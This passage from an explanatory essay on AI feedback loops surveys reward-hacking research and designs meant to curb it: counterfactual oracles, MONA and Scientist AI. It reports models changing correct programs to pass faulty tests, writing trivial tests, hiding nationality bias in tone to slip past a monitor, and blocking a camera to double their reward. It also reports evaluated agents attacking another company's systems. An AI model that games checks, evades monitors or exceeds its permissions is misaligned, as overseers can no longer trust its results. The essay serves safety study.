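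*COBALT* (2026) gave coding models deliberately incorrect tests. The models could change their programs but not the tests, so they should have kept a correct program even if it failed a bad test. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to pass the bad tests. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced some of this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, could start to game a task's specification by reflecting on their earlier attempts, without further training.

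A learning loop can build such a habit into a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions from its users, who had often given them to messages such as "bye, sending love!" The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they had a large one. The version trained with the large weight sometimes wrote "bye" over and over.

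The loop can also run through several models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) retells OpenAI's explanation of why versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's reward for a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models.

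The stray goodbyes and goblins did little damage, and the developers found both. But the same mechanism can operate when the stakes are higher. Wherever the measured result differs from what people want, more rounds of feedback can widen the difference. The designs below try to keep the useful part of feedback and remove the part that rewards a system for influencing the world.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

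An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still do harm, because its answers change what people do. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from its restrictions, the oracle can find that answer, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

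Their *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for such an answer. Each question goes through these steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. A random event, called an erasure, occurs with a small probability, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

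Write *F* for the quantity in question, *o* for the oracle's answer and *I* for a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*)

where *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, one that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. A simple example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* is equally likely to be 4 or 8, answering 6 gives an average squared error of 4, while answering 8 gives an average of 8. The oracle therefore does best to report the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer.

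Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody reads the prediction, a company's profit is a fixed number *b*, between 0 and 25. If investors and customers read it, the profit becomes 0.7·*b* + 0.6·*o*, where *o* is the prediction, so a higher prediction raises the profit.

Suppose a company has *b* = 6 and a forecast's score is 100 minus its squared error. An ordinary oracle is scored on what happens after people read its forecast. If it forecasts a profit of 6, the profit turns out to be 7.8 and the oracle scores 96.8. If it forecasts 10.5, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 and it scores 100, so its best answer is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

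The counterfactual oracle earns 100 for answering 6 in an erasure and 79.75 for answering 10.5. With erasures 1% of the time, the averages are 1 and about 0.8, so 6 is the better answer. The answer's effect on readers in the other 99% of cases adds nothing to either average. Persuading readers to release the oracle would also add nothing, and an answer that did so would probably score badly as a forecast.

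*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram that contains two copies of the world, one where people read the oracle's answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where no one reads the answer, so the diagram has no path from the oracle's influence on the real world to its reward.

The oracle still learns from feedback, but that feedback excludes the effects of its answers. It resembles the passive Atari networks in this way, but unlike them, it can get information about actions it hasn't tried. Once the automatic system knows the true profit, it can calculate the score for every possible answer, including those the oracle didn't give. In the experiment, the error on erased questions fell to zero.

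### What the oracle costs its users

Few answers contribute to training. If 1% are erased, 500 training episodes require about 50,000 questions. Erasing 50% would cut this to 1,000, but people would lose half the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions in each episode, so that one erasure yields many scores. This helps most when questions can be asked in batches and nobody urgently needs any one answer.

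After an erasure, people can't ask a second oracle instead. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would be a forecast for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer could influence the outcome. The design therefore requires people to go without an answer, which is tolerable for a profit forecast but much less so for an epidemic warning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. However, the model still has to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer. If that prediction is wrong, there are no real erasures to expose the mistake.

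The original design also works only if the automatic system can measure the outcome. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test it after an erasure. The automatic system must itself resist manipulation, because it reads the answer during an erasure.

The hardest questions are those whose outcome depends on whether people read the answer. In the company experiment, a perfect counterfactual forecast is too low by 30% of the original profit whenever people read it. For the most profitable company, the forecast is 25 and the actual profit is 32.5. This is an advantage when the forecast is a warning. If the oracle predicts that a flood will damage 1,000 homes, and people respond by building a barrier that saves the homes, the forecast was wrong about what happened but served its purpose. But the design can't be used to find directly which advice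 would help a patient most, because advice can't help if nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can handle more of these questions. People read all its answers, and its reward depends on what happens next, so the results do feed back into learning. The protection comes from limiting how much the oracle can say. It may choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. If the list names 32 companies, each answer carries at most 5 bits.

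This limit applies to each answer separately, so two oracles that each supply 5 bits can together produce any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous. People have to check and reward the first answer before they request the second. Each reward must also cover only one answer, or the oracle could get more reward from a series of harmless-looking answers that do harm together. Answers can still be self-fulfilling, for example if naming a company is enough to make investors buy its shares.

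### Training on approval instead of later results

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), is a method for training agents that, unlike an oracle, can run a shop or repair a program. It is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a reward that the agent collects later.

The Q-learning program that valued opening a door at 9, because a coin worth 10 lay behind it, shows the difference. If jamming the door makes a faulty counter record the coin twice, ordinary reinforcement learning passes back the discounted reward, 0.9 × 20 = 18. The program then learns to jam the door, even if nobody knows that the counter is faulty.

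MONA doesn't pass back any later reward. An overseer judges in advance how useful each action is likely to be, and training uses only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer can see why opening a door might lead to a coin, and might give that action an approval score of 9. Jamming the door makes no sense to the overseer, so it gets little or no approval. The overseer doesn't have to discover the fault in the counter. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

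Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a matching result. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to use each action to influence every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent could therefore still benefit from misleading the overseer about its current action.

MONA keeps the feedback loop within a task, so the agent still observes the result of each step before it takes the next. It removes the learning loop between an action and its later results. Training relies instead on a person's foresight about those results, or on a model that stands in for it.

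### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

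The ordinary agent earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agent wrote better programs, according to the researchers' separate, thorough tests. Both agents tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The researchers had told both agents to act as bad programmers so they would have something to learn, which may have affected what they tried.

The second setting involved invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

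0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

The ordinary agent scored above this limit. It almost never triggered a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality, but it described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the swap made no difference to its score.

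The monitor doesn't seem to have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still used tone. The model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent's task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the original researchers' published data. Ordinary training produced the trick in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the trick occurred in 0.0% of games and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an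 agent that always used the trick, and the agent unlearned it.

In these games the approval came from a calculation with the right behaviour built in. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with approval that a program had learned from examples. The best version never used the trick, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to use it. Heath's training runs also had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

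A further test with loans shows why the loop has to stay open. Approval for a summary depended on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. Basing approval on observed results had reconnected the summary to the later reward.

### What MONA gives up

By design, a MONA agent won't learn strategies that work for reasons nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The agent can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, the agent performs at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action at every step.

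MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Shorter steps allow fewer such tricks but give the overseer more decisions to judge. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for present systems, where they think better monitoring is usually enough.

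### Scientist AI and the loops that remain

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another agent's proposed action if it estimates that the risk of harm is too high.

| Design | Within-task loop | Learning loop | What people contribute |
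|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | None: it answers and shuts down | Kept, but only from answers nobody reads | They act on the other answers |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | None within a question | Kept, including the effects of its answers | They choose the list of safe answers |
| Scientist AI | None: it doesn't act | Kept for observations, without rewards for the effects of its answers | They decide what to do with its estimates |
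| MONA | Kept | Cut between an action and its later results | They judge each step in advance |

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail would put it back inside a loop. When it blocks another agent's action, that agent can observe the block and propose something else. If the agent also learns from which proposals succeed, training will favour actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, including unsafe ones. The combined system would then pursue a goal even though the guardrail has none, as Worley warned could happen when open-loop systems are joined.

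### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems that only advise people will be outcompeted by agents. An advisory system has to wait for a person to read and carry out each suggestion, so businesses have a reason to remove the person. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can learn more by choosing which experiments to run, which data to collect and how to use its computing time.

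Much of what has happened since fits this prediction, including the spread of harnesses and of training in interactive environments. Closing the loop is also easy, since a basic harness is only a short program.

The first MONA experiment is a partial reply. The agent with the fuller learning loop earned a higher measured reward but wrote worse programs. If a measure is poor and customers can eventually tell that the product is worse, a company may do better by leaving part of the loop open. This reply fails where the measure is accurate, as in Go, because the agent with the fuller loop really is better. A legal restriction such as Worley's could remove the competitive pressure among the companies it covers, but not the pressure from companies it doesn't cover.

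### Whether people can correct the errors instead

A system without feedback can't detect that its own answers are doing harm. Suppose a counterfactual oracle recommends drug doses, and patients who take them develop a rare side effect. The oracle learns only from episodes in which nobody took its advice, so the harm never appears in its training data. The design protects people from manipulation by removing information that could also have been used to correct accidental errors. Doctors have to notice the side effect and change the system themselves.

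In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked another company's systems. The next month, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. The pause shows that people can stop a learning loop from outside, but it came after the attack.

This delay matters more when the environment amplifies errors. If an error grows by 1% with each action, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 actions and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. A weekly review may be frequent enough for an agent that acts ten times a week but useless for one that acts thousands of times an hour.

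Some writers on AI risk conclude that no feedback loop run by humans could keep a highly capable system safe. They argue that checking an action's effects takes more work than performing it, and that small side effects can grow during the check. Some extend the argument to automatic monitors, since a monitor would also have effects that something else has to check.

The data-rate theorem requires information only about errors that grow, because the rest fade by themselves, so the argument should not require someone to track every side effect. People can also slow the growth or limit the damage, as factory engineers do when they cap the size and speed of each adjustment. For example, people can let an agent edit a copy of a file freely but require approval before the copy replaces the original.

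That reply assumes that people know which errors grow and which actions they can undo. In a factory, they have decades of experience to draw on. A new kind of agent may find ways to cause lasting damage that nobody has listed, and limiting the number of actions won't help if a single action can cause that damage.
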